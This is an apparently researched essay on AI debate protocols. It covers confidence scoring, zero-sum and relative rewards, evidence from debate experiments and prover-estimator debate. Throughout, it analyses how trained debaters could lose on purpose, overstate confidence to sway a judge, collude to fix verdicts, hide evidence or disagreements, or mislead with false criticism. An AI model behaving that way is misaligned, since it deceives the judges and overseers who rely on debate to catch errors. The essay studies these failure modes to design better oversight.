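| 60% | 63% | 61% | 80% | 64% |
| 80% | 90% | 82% | 100% | 84% |

The bonus that stops a debater from losing on purpose thus encourages it to report too much confidence when the judge can see the report. A trainer can keep the bonus and avoid this side effect by hiding the report from the judge, because the report then can't help the debater win.

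Changing the scoring rule solves only part of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there are cases in which the only honest report is not the best one. Under fairly mild conditions, an honest report strictly between 0 and 100% is almost never best. With two possible outcomes, a trainer who knows the maximum slope of f can design a rule that keeps the error as small as desired. Such a rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, and the difference grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given maximum slope. The method could therefore apply to a debate between two answers, but not to a single report spread over three or more. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that strictly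 proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that do deter it in a model that includes audits.

Sometimes no honest report exists, because whichever forecast is given, the resulting risk is different. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% is too high because the patient then gets the care, and a forecast of 20% is too low because the patient doesn't. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, at which the hospital withholds the care. A judge who became suspicious of any debater claiming more than 70% confidence could create the same problem.

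When the report is scored against the true answer, the debater can't influence the outcome it is scored on, but a visible report can still affect a separate reward for winning. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) analyse this combination in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*. Their AI agent reports its chance of success and receives a proper score for that report, plus a reward if an overseer approves its action. They assume that the report doesn't affect whether the action succeeds. In the debate version, the true answer replaces success and a favourable verdict replaces approval.

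If the chance of approval rises linearly with the report, a Brier-scored agent adds the same amount to every report, except near the limits of 0 and 100%. With a slope of 0.2 and equal weights, it adds 10 percentage points, which a trainer could subtract. A threshold does more damage because it can make agents with different beliefs give the same report. In Lovén and Tarkoma's main example, the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth a 0.09 reduction in Brier loss to the agent. An agent that believes its chance is 40% will exaggerate by up to 30 points, because 0.3² = 0.09. If the overseer approves only reports of 70% or more, exactly the right agents get approval, but everyone between 40% and 70% reports 70%.

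*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) suggests adding a payment that offsets the expert's stake in the decision, so that the expert's total reward is again a proper score. To apply this to debate, a trainer would need to know how much each of the debater's reports changes the judge's mind. Even for a trainer who knew that, it would be easier to hide the reports from the judge.

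Irving and colleagues wanted opponents to attack overstated confidence, which they can't do if a debater's stated confidence is hidden from them. A trainer could show the number to the opponent and remove any mention of it from the judge's transcript. A debater could still write "I am certain" in its arguments, but the trainer wouldn't score those words as a forecast.

There is little evidence on whether debaters report different confidence when others can see it. Prasad and Nguyen found that average bets were about the same whether or not debaters could see each other's, though some models' public bets differed strategically from their private reasoning. The study did not train the models on these bets, and it showed the bets to opponents rather than using them to persuade a judge, so the small difference in averages is weak evidence of what debaters would learn if they were rewarded.

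### Training that takes the verdict as given

The distortions above arise because the debater chooses its report or arguments with their effect on the score in mind. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a training process can reach honest reports if it holds the outcome fixed while improving the prediction. In the example with a slope of 0.2 and an honest report of 80%, a debater that starts by reporting 50% wins 74% of the time. If the trainer moves the report to 74% without counting the effect of that change, the debater wins 78.8% of the time. That becomes the next report, and the process approaches 80%. This works when the judge responds weakly enough to changes in the report for the reports to converge. If there are several honest reports, the starting point can determine which one the debater learns.

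Ordinary reinforcement learning on a whole debate makes every part of a high-scoring transcript more likely, including a weak argument that made defeat easy to forecast. If the confidence report is private, a trainer could prevent this by rewarding the arguments and the report separately, as Ma and colleagues did with answers and confidence. This isn't enough when the judge sees the report, because a report that sways the judge can still earn a better score. The trainer would instead have to fit the reports to recorded verdicts, treating each verdict as fixed.

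Hudson lists ways a model might still learn to influence outcomes when training doesn't directly reward it. The model might search for the prediction with the best expected score, or developers might select among models by their results. A habit learned on past data, where forecasts couldn't affect outcomes, might also carry over into a setting where they can. If a trainer updates the arguments and the report separately but then keeps the version of the debater with the lowest Brier loss, that selection would again reward deliberately losing debates.

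## How much reason to argue against each other remains

When debaters are rewarded for winning, one's gain is the other's loss, so each always has a reason to find mistakes in the other's case and show them to the judge. Scoring them on stated confidence instead can weaken or remove that reason. One measure of what remains is a debater's stake in the verdict, which is the difference in its reward between the two possible rulings. If the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, each debater's stake is 2.

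### Separate scores

Let debater A defend answer X and debater B defend answer Y. Each reports the probability that the judge will rule for X, and the trainer scores each report separately by its Brier loss against the verdict. If A reports a, its loss is (1 − a)² when X wins and a² when Y wins. Its stake in a verdict for X is therefore

a² − (1 − a)² = 2a − 1.

If A reports 80% for X, its stake in a verdict for X is 0.6. If B, which is supposed to defend Y, reports 60% for X, its stake in the same verdict is 0.2. Both debaters then score better if X wins, so neither has a reason to look for errors in X. The same thing happens whenever both reports fall on the same side of 50%.

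Debaters who can coordinate can do even better. Suppose both always argue for whichever answer appears first in the question, and both report near certainty that it will win. If the judge agrees, both losses are close to the minimum of zero, so neither debater can gain much by deviating. The verdict then depends on the order of the answers rather than the truth. Two independently trained debaters might rarely find such a convention, but one model often plays both roles in debate training, which makes the convention easier to learn.

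Scoring against the true answer removes the benefit of colluding to fix the verdict, but debaters can still gain by coordinating the probabilities they report. Suppose debater A believes answer X has an 80% chance of being right and debater B believes it has a 60% chance. If they report honestly, their combined Brier loss is 0.20 when X is right and 1.00 when it is wrong. If both report 70% instead, the combined loss is 0.02 lower in each case, at 0.18 and 0.98. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example with three forecasters who put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. If they all report the same number, anywhere from 54.6% to 63.7%, their combined payment rises whether or not it rains. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) explains that forecasters who disagree always have an opportunity like this when a strictly proper rule pays each of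 them separately.

Each debater in the example expects its own score to get slightly worse, so the deal works only if they can share the savings. A trainer who updated a single model on the sum of the two scores would give it an incentive to make the deal, and the model would learn to hide disagreements, which are what an overseer most needs to see.

The 2021 paper also constructs a payment rule that keeps honest reporting optimal and prevents a guaranteed joint profit. Under that rule, forecasters could still collude to raise their expected payments. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) provides rules that prevent this too.

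### The argument for zero-sum debate

The concern about shared incentives goes back to a 2020 argument that debate is safe only if it stays zero-sum. A debater with an even chance of winning might notice a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would confuse the judge 10% of the time and otherwise raise the debater's chance of winning to 55%. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

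If a confused judge declares a draw worth 0, pointing out the flaw has an expected reward of 0.495 − 0.405 = 0.09, while keeping quiet earns 0. If the trainer instead penalises both debaters for an inconclusive debate, the expected reward for pointing out the flaw falls to 0.495 − 0.505 = −0.01, so the debater leaves a fatal flaw unmentioned because of a penalty that seems to encourage clear debates. More generally, if the debaters' total reward can change, a debater has to weigh exposing an error against keeping that total high.

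Critics replied that a zero-sum reward doesn't guarantee that trained debaters have opposite goals. Suppose a person always presses a button to reward the winner during training. One debater might come to value the press itself, while the other objects only to the electrical signal that follows. They could then cooperate to disconnect the button and have someone press it. Even debaters with opposite goals can cooperate if their beliefs differ, just as two enemies might agree that the first should eat something he believes is chocolate and the second believes is poison.

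The defence was that copies of one model would share most of their beliefs, and that an AI with unintended goals is a problem for any training method. Kenton and colleagues take a similar position. They accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win, and that misaligned debaters could easily collude to fool the judge. They hope to start with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude and to train them in a way that discourages collusion.

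### Relative scores

A trainer can make confidence scores zero-sum by subtracting one debater's score from the other's. If A and B report probabilities a and b that X will win, A's relative Brier score is B's loss minus A's loss:

- (1 − b)² − (1 − a)² if the judge rules for X;
- b² − a² if the judge rules for Y.

B receives the same amounts with the opposite sign. The difference between the two lines is A's stake in the verdict, which simplifies to 2(a − b), or twice the disagreement. If A reports 80% and B reports 60%, A receives 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12 if X wins and 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28 if Y wins. A's stake is therefore 0.40, and B has an equal stake in the other direction. Both debaters think X is more likely to win, but B has a reason to argue for Y.

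The table shows each debater's stake in a verdict for X. A negative number means the debater does better if Y wins. For comparison, the win reward gives A a stake of +2 and B a stake of −2 in every row.

| Reports that X will win (A, B) | Separate Brier: A, B | Relative Brier: A, B | Relative log: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | +0.80, −0.80 | +1.60, −1.60 | +4.39, −4.39 |
| 80%, 60% | +0.60, +0.20 | +0.40, −0.40 | +0.98, −0.98 |
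| 99.99%, 98% | +1.00, +0.96 | +0.04, −0.04 | +5.32, −5.32 |
| 80%, 80% | +0.60, +0.60 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The relative Brier score gives debaters as much at stake as the win reward only when one reports 100% and the other 0%. When they report 80% and 60%, the stake is a fifth as large, and in Barnes and Christiano's 98% example it is a fiftieth as large. The log score gives them a much larger stake in that example because its stake is the difference between the debaters' log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(b/(1 − b)), which can be large even when both reports are close to 100%.

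Debaters who report the same confidence have no stake in the judge's decision, because each scores zero either way. This is true even if both report 90% for a wrong answer. Such an agreement is stable if neither debater knows of an error, or if neither could make the judge see it. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so they will often be in this position.

When one debater knows of an error it can explain, the relative score rewards breaking the agreement. Suppose the convention is to support the first answer, and both debaters report a 100% chance that it wins. If B can cut that chance to 30% by arguing against the answer, B can report 30% and expect a relative score of (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. Under separate scores, doing this would raise B's expected loss from zero to 0.21.

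A zero-sum score also rules out the guaranteed joint profit from averaging reports, because the combined score is always zero. Debaters with different beliefs can still both expect to gain by exaggerating their differences. If A thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and B thinks it is 60% likely, each expects a relative score of 0.04 from reporting honestly. If they agree to report 100% and 40%, each expects 0.12. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so they can't both be right, and training on actual outcomes would not reward both of them for the deal.

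### What zero-sum scoring removes

If X has a chance w of winning, A's expected Brier loss is (a − w)² + w(1 − w) and B's is (b − w)² + w(1 − w). Subtracting one from the other gives A an expected relative score of

(b − w)² − (a − w)².

The term w(1 − w), which rewards separately scored debaters for making the verdict predictable, cancels because a more predictable verdict helps both debaters equally.

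Hudson proves a general result of this kind for forecasters who advise a decision maker. Each forecaster predicts what would happen under every available action. The decision maker judges each action by its most favourable prediction and takes the one that looks best. Each forecaster then receives a proper score for its prediction about that action, minus the average score of the others. The result is that with two or more forecasters, every equilibrium leads to the action the decision maker would have chosen with full knowledge, and to honest predictions about that action.

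In Hudson's example, a forecaster gains by making an action with a 50% chance of a good outcome look worse than one with a 25% chance. If this forecaster reports 20% for the better action and an honest rival reports 50%, the decision maker uses the rival's more favourable prediction and still picks the better action, and the liar's expected score is 0.22 nats below the rival's. If the lie had changed the decision, both forecasters would have benefited equally from the more predictable outcome, so the liar would have had no advantage over the rival.

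Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes and forecasters alike, can guarantee this, so incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Such forecasters all earn an expected score of zero in equilibrium, so the rule removes the reward for steering the decision but doesn't add a reward for being informative.

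The experiments relax the assumption about knowledge slightly. Hudson trained small models to predict the results of eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes. A simulated decision maker chose among the actions at random, favouring those with better predicted results. The training deliberately allowed the models to improve their scores by influencing the choice. Without the zero-sum score, the models became very accurate about the actions the decision maker chose, but their accuracy across all actions soon fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision maker's results kept improving.

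Hudson tested the model against two kinds of rival, an exact copy and a copy with some internal connections randomly switched off, which made the two predictions differ slightly. Both worked about equally well. A second experiment started with models that had already learned to influence decisions. Training against the slightly different rival corrected this faster and more fully than training that removed the reward for influence. It is encouraging that small differences between rivals didn't lead to dishonesty, but these were toy problems and the models could not argue.

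A relative score removes the reward for a predictable verdict but creates a new problem. Debaters can influence the verdict by arguing, so they are rewarded for surprising their opponent. If A reports honestly, so that a = w, its expected relative score is (b − w)². A therefore gains by moving w away from b in either direction. Suppose B has reported 60% for X and A has one speech left. If A can make a win for X certain, it earns 0.16. If it concedes, so that X is certain to lose, it earns 0.36.

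If the trainer asks for both reports after the last speech and both debaters predict the verdict equally well, each scores zero no matter how it argued, so neither has a reason to argue well.

A win bonus can discourage surprise concessions. Suppose a debater's reward gives weight 1 − L to the result, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and weight L to the relative Brier score. If A and B report probabilities a and b that A's side will win, A gets 1 − L + 2L(a − b) more for winning than for losing. This difference is smallest, at 1 − 3L, when A reports 0% and B reports 100%. Winning is therefore never worse than losing if L is at most one third. The limit was one half with separate scores, so relative scoring leaves a smaller share of the reward for accurate reports.

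### Keeping information from a rival

Contests between human forecasters show another problem with comparing scores. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examines sites where forecasters earn points or prizes for being more accurate than others. A forecaster who shares a useful fact helps rivals catch up, and one who spreads false information can make rivals' forecasts worse.

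Nine of the top ten forecasters on one site, Metaculus, commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast, with the lowest at 0.7%, and the tenth commented on 60%. One top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less after realising that sharing was a disadvantage, especially in contests with prize money. The organisers of a Metaculus contest on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes began requiring at least three comments from each participant. Sempere and Lawsen have no comparison group of forecasters without competitive scoring, so the low rates could partly reflect the effort of writing comments.

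They found less evidence of deliberate deception. They describe fake polls that misled traders on the betting site PredictIt. After one fake poll, the price of a bet on a US senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents. The hoaxers may mainly have wanted to embarrass journalists, however. They also note that other forecasters often point out weak reasoning, which discourages unconvincing explanations.

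The same incentives arise in debate. Suppose the trainer scores reports against the true answer, both debaters think X is 60% likely to be right, and A finds evidence that raises its belief to 95%. Under separate scores, A gains the same amount whether or not it shares the evidence. Under a relative score, A earns nothing if it shares the evidence and B also moves to 95%. If A hides it and B stays at 60%, A expects 0.35², or about 0.12. If A can mislead B into reporting 30%, A expects about 0.42. Relative scoring therefore gives A a reason to hide evidence from B, which usually means hiding it from the judge too.

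Collecting B's report before A speaks would help, because A's evidence could then no longer improve B's score. If the trainer scores the reports against the verdict, A also gains by convincing the judge. Suppose the evidence raises X's chance of winning from 60% to 95%, and the trainer puts two thirds of the weight on winning and one third on the relative score. A's expected reward is about 0.67 if it presents the evidence, 0.40 if it hides it and 0.12 if it concedes unexpectedly. Presenting the evidence is best, but mostly because of the weight on winning, which also rewards misleading arguments.

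A trainer should not turn relative scores into a prize for finishing first. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions with numerical answers. It finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it reported honestly and 17.3% of the time when it distorted its forecasts on two questions. The incentive to distort any one forecast shrank considerably after about ten questions. A debate over one claim has only one question, which is why giving a win to the debater with the closer figure works so badly in the 98% example.

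### The reward for looking for evidence

A debater must find an error before it can expose one. Under a proper scoring rule, the value of searching for errors depends on how sure the debater already is. For example, if a debater is 50% sure of its side, a check that points to the right answer 90% of the time cuts its expected Brier loss by 0.16.

For a debater who is 95% sure, the check confirms its view 86% of the time, raising its belief to 99.4%. The other 14% of the time, its belief falls to 68%. Its expected loss falls from 0.0475 to 0.0355, a gain of 0.012. If the effort of checking is equivalent to losing 0.02 of score, the uncertain debater will check and the confident one won't, even though the confident one is wrong one time in 20. Under the log score, the gains are 0.37 nats at 50% confidence and 0.08 at 95%, so the reward for checking falls less steeply as confidence rises.

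Scoring the debater relative to its opponent doesn't increase this gain. Sempere and Lawsen point out that subtracting other people's scores doesn't change a forecaster's incentive if the forecaster can't affect those scores.

Rewarding debaters for winning gives the one on the unlikely side more reason to search than the Brier score does. Suppose B's reward is the judge's confidence in Y, currently 5%. B runs the same check and tells the judge the result only if it is unfavourable to X. This happens 14% of the time and raises the judge's confidence in Y to 32%, so B gains 0.038 on average, about three times the gain under the Brier score. This assumes that the judge draws no conclusion when B says nothing. The win reward also gives B a reason to report what it finds, which a score against the true answer doesn't.

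Economists have studied why partisans might uncover more evidence than a neutral investigator. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives the best-known argument, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out its model and extends it. In this model, an employer can make one of two opposite changes, such as raising or cutting a budget, or change nothing. The employer adopts a change if there is evidence for only that one, and changes nothing if there is evidence for both or neither. The employer can base payments on the decision, but not on the evidence or the effort spent finding it.

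A single investigator will not examine both sides under these conditions. Suppose the investigator is paid more if the budget changes than if it stays the same. After finding evidence for a larger budget, the investigator can only lose money by looking for evidence for a smaller one, because finding it would cancel out the first discovery and leave the budget unchanged. If the investigator is paid at least as much when the budget stays the same, they can collect the payment without looking for anything.

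Hiring two advocates solves the problem. Suppose each search costs K and succeeds 30% of the time. An advocate's change goes ahead if it finds evidence and its rival doesn't, which happens 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time. Paying an advocate K/0.21, or about 4.8 times K, when its change goes ahead just covers the expected cost of the search. The employer then gets both sides investigated properly and pays no more than the work costs. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension, also finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

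This argument applies directly to rewards based on the verdict, but less well to scores against the true answer. Under a proper scoring rule, more information never lowers a truthful forecaster's expected score, ignoring the effort of getting it. A debater that is already 90% confident can still lower its expected Brier loss by 0.035 with another independent check that is 90% accurate, even though an unfavourable result would reduce its confidence to 50%. A single scored debater therefore has a reason to examine both sides, but that reason weakens as its confidence grows.

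The economic model also assumes that advocates can't fake or conceal evidence. Debaters can do both.

Beniers and colleagues' extension adds a second round of searching. Once one advocate has found evidence, the other can at best restore the status quo, so it stops searching unless the employer also pays it for that outcome. The employer can reduce the cost by having the advocates search in turn and setting the second one's payment after seeing what the first has found. Debates between a proposer and a critic already follow this order. A relative score gives the critic little reason to continue once the proposer has made a strong case and both report 95% confidence. A trainer could keep the critic searching by rewarding it more for overturning a convincing answer, but this would also increase the reward for misleading criticism.

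If the judge can verify each piece of evidence, debaters who care only about winning can reveal a lot without stating any confidence. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who asks two economists for four historical examples each on the effects of minimum wages. One economist has 32 supporting examples and the other has eight, so both can supply four. The politician can still learn who has more by announcing an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven-letter names, because the economist with more examples is more likely to satisfy it.

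In the general version, the judge ranks all possible arguments at random and picks whoever presents the higher-ranked one. The economist with 32 examples can choose four of them in 35,960 ways, while the economist with eight can choose four in only 70 ways. If every set of four has a random rank, the economist with less evidence wins about 0.2% of the time. The method works only if the side that deserves to win has more valid arguments available, and a debater who can fabricate evidence would defeat it.

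### What an opponent added in two experiments

Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of how much the adversarial part of debate matters. Neither scored debaters on their stated confidence, so any lesson for debaters who are scored that way is indirect.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that training the solver, Alice, with the critic, Bob, closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on a judge's votes and training on the true answers. The estimate is based on four training runs with Bob, three without Bob, and only one on the true answers.

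The researchers matched each debater against earlier and later versions of the other to see when each was learning. Bob improved for roughly the first quarter of training and Alice for roughly the first 40%. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did later. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems.

A relative Brier score would discourage Bob from making hopeless objections but still reward him for misleading ones that work. If he agrees with Alice and both report a 95% chance that the judge will accept her solution, he earns zero. If he attacks her solution, reports 5% and doesn't sway the judge, he expects to lose 0.81. But if a misleading attack would cut the chance to 50% while Alice still reports 95%, he can report 50% and expect to gain 0.20.

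Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws, and separately tried using a critic that did not train alongside Alice. In these preliminary tests, debate did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. They conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice. The result for draws suggests a risk for relative scores, because debaters who agree have no stake in the verdict, much as in a draw. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers reported the two changes together and did not measure how either affected Bob's effort.

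A critic can be useful without being honest. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, the training reward overcame the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. When they weakened the judge and told both debaters to mislead, Alice's accuracy again recovered, but Bob kept inventing errors and the judge became less reliable. This may be acceptable if the trainer wants only good solutions, as Kenton and colleagues do, but it isn't if people will also read the critic's probabilities.

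Elasky and colleagues tested a less adversarial critic without training any of the models. Their critic read a proposed answer and decided whether to agree with it, so both debaters could be right or both could be wrong. They compared this setup with a proposer defending its answer alone, using five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on three pairs, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and made no difference on the other two.

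Most of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement. On the pairs that benefited, full debates and debates that stopped after the openings led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time. The judges on those pairs also accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. On the code problems, replacing the critic with a second adviser who defended its own answer did not produce the same benefit, so extra text alone doesn't explain the gain.

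On the three successful pairs, judges who saw the critic's opening performed within 3 points of the critic, which suggests that they were largely adopting its opinion. The ability that mattered here was telling right answers from wrong ones, and Elasky and colleagues' critic did this without any reward for winning. A proper score against the true answer would train that ability and let the critic report 70% confidence instead of choosing between agreeing and disagreeing. Elasky and colleagues caution that rebuttals might still be valuable in training, and Kenton and colleagues' finding that rebuttals helped a weakened judge supports that possibility.

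A probability alone would probably not be enough. On one of the unsuccessful pairs, OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of them when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. With a critic, the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of checking it. The judges on the successful pairs tested the answer using the critic's specific objections, such as an input that would make a program fail. Scoring the critic on accuracy would reward it for recognising that the program is wrong, but the trainer would need a separate reward for finding that input and showing it to the judge.

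## Protocols that reward both probability estimates and finding errors

A relative score rewards each debater both for estimating probabilities accurately and for exposing its rival's errors, and these aims can conflict. Two proposals assign these tasks to different models. In prover-estimator debate, one debater makes an argument and bets against the other's probabilities. In market making, one model predicts the judge's final belief, and another is rewarded for changing that prediction.

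### Errors that nobody can find

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) aims to address obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is an error but neither can locate it. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this problem arises in natural designs for debates that split a question into smaller ones.

Suppose x is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. A fast calculation called the Miller–Rabin test shows that the claim is false, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The dishonest debater divides the numbers that could be x's smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Nine of these ten claims are true. The honest debater knows that one is false but can only guess which. It challenges one range,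 and the dishonest debater divides that range into ten again. After six rounds, the honest debater has one chance in a million of having picked the range that contains the factor every time.

Barnes and Christiano used a similar example and didn't expect it to cause trouble in practice. They became concerned after debates between people, in which dishonest debaters could often build arguments like this that were hard to tell apart from honest ones. Accurate probabilities alone don't solve the problem, because the accurate probability for each claim in a long argument is close to 100%.

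In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem with doubly-efficient debate, a protocol in which the debaters write out the entire argument in a form a human could check. This loses much of the efficiency gained by following a single line of disagreement, which prover-estimator debate is designed to keep.

### The rounds and the payoff

The debaters are a prover and an estimator. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026, the debate goes as follows:

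1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from those probabilities labels each subclaim true or false. A fixed rule works out whether the current claim would then be true, and the result settles the prover's bet.
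5. The prover picks one subclaim to be the next current claim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat.
6. In the last round the judge decides whether the current claim is true, which settles the last bet.

Let p be the estimator's probability for the current claim, and let z be 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. The prover receives s(z − p), where s is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator receives −s(z − p). Later bets carry more weight. The prover also gets a small starting reward if a random draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer.

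Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 0.9 chance of being true, the real chance is 0.6, and the prover says "too high". The prover loses 0.1 if the claim is true and gains 0.9 if it is false. Ignoring the weight, its expected reward is 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.3, which equals the estimator's error.

### Why the estimator does best to be accurate

This payment is linear in p, so it isn't a proper scoring rule by itself. If the prover always said "too high", the estimator would receive z − p and would do best to report 0. The estimator stays accurate because the prover sees the estimate before choosing a direction. If the estimator reports 0 for a claim with a 0.6 chance of being true, the prover says "too low" and earns 0.6 on average. Against a prover who knows the real chance q, an estimator who reports p loses |p − q| on average, which is zero only when p = q.

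The prover must also bet before it learns the outcome. If it could wait, it would always pick the winning direction, and the estimator would lose |z − p| every time. The table gives the estimator's expected reward in each case when the true probability is 0.6.

| Estimator's report | Prover always says "too high" | Prover bets after seeing the report | Prover bets after seeing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
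| 0 | +0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.48 |
| 0.9 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.42 |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Best report | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The estimator's incentive to be accurate is limited by what the prover knows. A Brier score would penalise the estimator for reporting 0.9 instead of 0.6 regardless of its opponent. In this protocol, if the prover can't tell whether 0.9 is too high or too low, its bets earn nothing on average and the estimator loses nothing. This weakness also makes the protocol work against obfuscated arguments, because the estimator doesn't have to know more than the prover.

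In the factoring example, the estimator reports a 0% chance that x is prime. When the prover presents its ten ranges, the estimator reports that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, or 1 − 1/q for q ranges. If the prover picks a range and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. If it divides the range again, the estimator reports a 1% chance that the claim about each smaller range is false, so the prover is no better off and the estimator never has to find the factor.

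For this to work, the estimator has to report on combinations of subclaims. If it gave each of the ten claims about ranges an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 35%, which contradicts its report that x is certainly not prime. The prover could say that the first estimate was too low and earn 0.35. Barnes and Christiano's conditional questions address the same kind of dependence.

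### Stable arguments

The estimator's strategy can also work against a correct argument. Suppose an honest prover's claim depends on ten subclaims, all true, and fails if any is false. A dishonest estimator can again report that exactly one is false, which gives the main claim a 0% chance when it is certainly true. The prover can pick any subclaim and say "too low", but the estimator is off by only 0.1 on each one. If every subclaim splits into ten more, the error shrinks to 0.01, so the estimator loses very little by giving a completely false report about the main claim.

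Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in each subclaim's estimate change the resulting probability of the main claim by at most ρε. The ten-part argument above has ρ = 10.

A claim is more stable when it rests on evidence that adds up. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, the claim is that a majority of studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. If 40 of 60 studies are favourable, a critic must overturn ten of those to remove the majority. If the critic picks the ten at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being overturned, and the claim is certain to fail. No other way of distributing the doubt lowers the claim's probability more relative to the doubt about each study, so ρ = 100%/25% = 4. If the estimator understates the reliability of each study by 5 percentage points,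 it can therefore understate the probability of the main claim by at most 20 points.

The weight of the bets grows by a factor of ρ each round, reaching 1 in the last, so that the estimator does not gain by lying. If ρ = 4 and the debate has one split, the weights are 1/16 for the starting reward, 1/4 for the first bet and 1 for the last. If the prover correctly says that the main claim is true and the estimator reports 60%, the prover's expected starting reward falls by 0.4/16 = 0.025.

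If the estimator is now accurate about the subclaims, they imply that the main claim is true, and the prover's bet of "too low" earns 0.4/4 = 0.1. If it instead understates the subclaims to stay consistent with 60%, stability means that it must be off by at least 0.1 on one of them, and the prover earns 0.1 by taking that subclaim to the judge. Either way, the estimator loses 0.1 to save 0.025, and mixing the two options doesn't help.

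### What the theorem guarantees

The first half of the main theorem, completeness, guarantees an honest prover a minimum expected reward. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, it can earn an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds of splitting, regardless of the estimator's behavior or computing power. With ρ = 4 and two rounds of splitting, this minimum is 1/64, or about 0.016.

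The second half, soundness, limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For any prover there is an estimator, built from the prover's own abilities plus some extra computing, that holds the prover's average reward to

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that more computing can shrink. With the same numbers, a prover who is right on 80% of questions earns at most 0.0125 plus the margin, so it would gain by being right more often. This half doesn't require stability, since a dishonest prover could choose an unstable argument on purpose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that stability matters for the protocol's usefulness but not for its safety. A correct answer may go unrewarded if its only argument is fragile, but a false answer doesn't profit.

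One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. As with repeated votes from one judge, this doesn't help if the pieces all share the same flaw. The protocol doesn't check whether the pieces are independent, so a trainer who relies on such votes needs another way to establish that, and safety then also depends on their independence.

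A second theorem describes the result of training. Suppose the prover settles on a strategy, and the estimator then plays nearly its best response to it. At an equilibrium of this kind, the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided that stability and the prover's ability to answer its own subclaims each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. To guarantee 90% accuracy with ρ = 4 and two rounds of splitting (d = 2), each can fail on at most about 0.03% of questions. The guarantee is about average rewards, so the payoff of a particular debate doesn't necessarily show who was right.

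### The cost of the estimator

The estimator in the proof consults the prover's strategy up to about q × 2^(3q) × nd²/η² times in each round, where n is the length of the question. Each additional subclaim multiplies this bound by a little more than eight, because the estimator has to handle every combination of true and false subclaims. Going from three subclaims to ten makes it about seven million times larger. An argument that presented all 60 drug studies at once would require too many consultations to be practical, so the prover would have to arrange the studies in small groups. The margin η has to be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1) to be useful, so with ρ = 4 each extra round of splitting multiplies the bound by at least 16.

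These figures are upper limits from one particular construction, and a neural network might learn good estimates with much less computation. But the proof doesn't show how to train one. It improves the estimates step by step wherever the prover could tell them apart from the truth, and each step requires the true answers. The procedure proves only that a suitable estimator exists, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run it.

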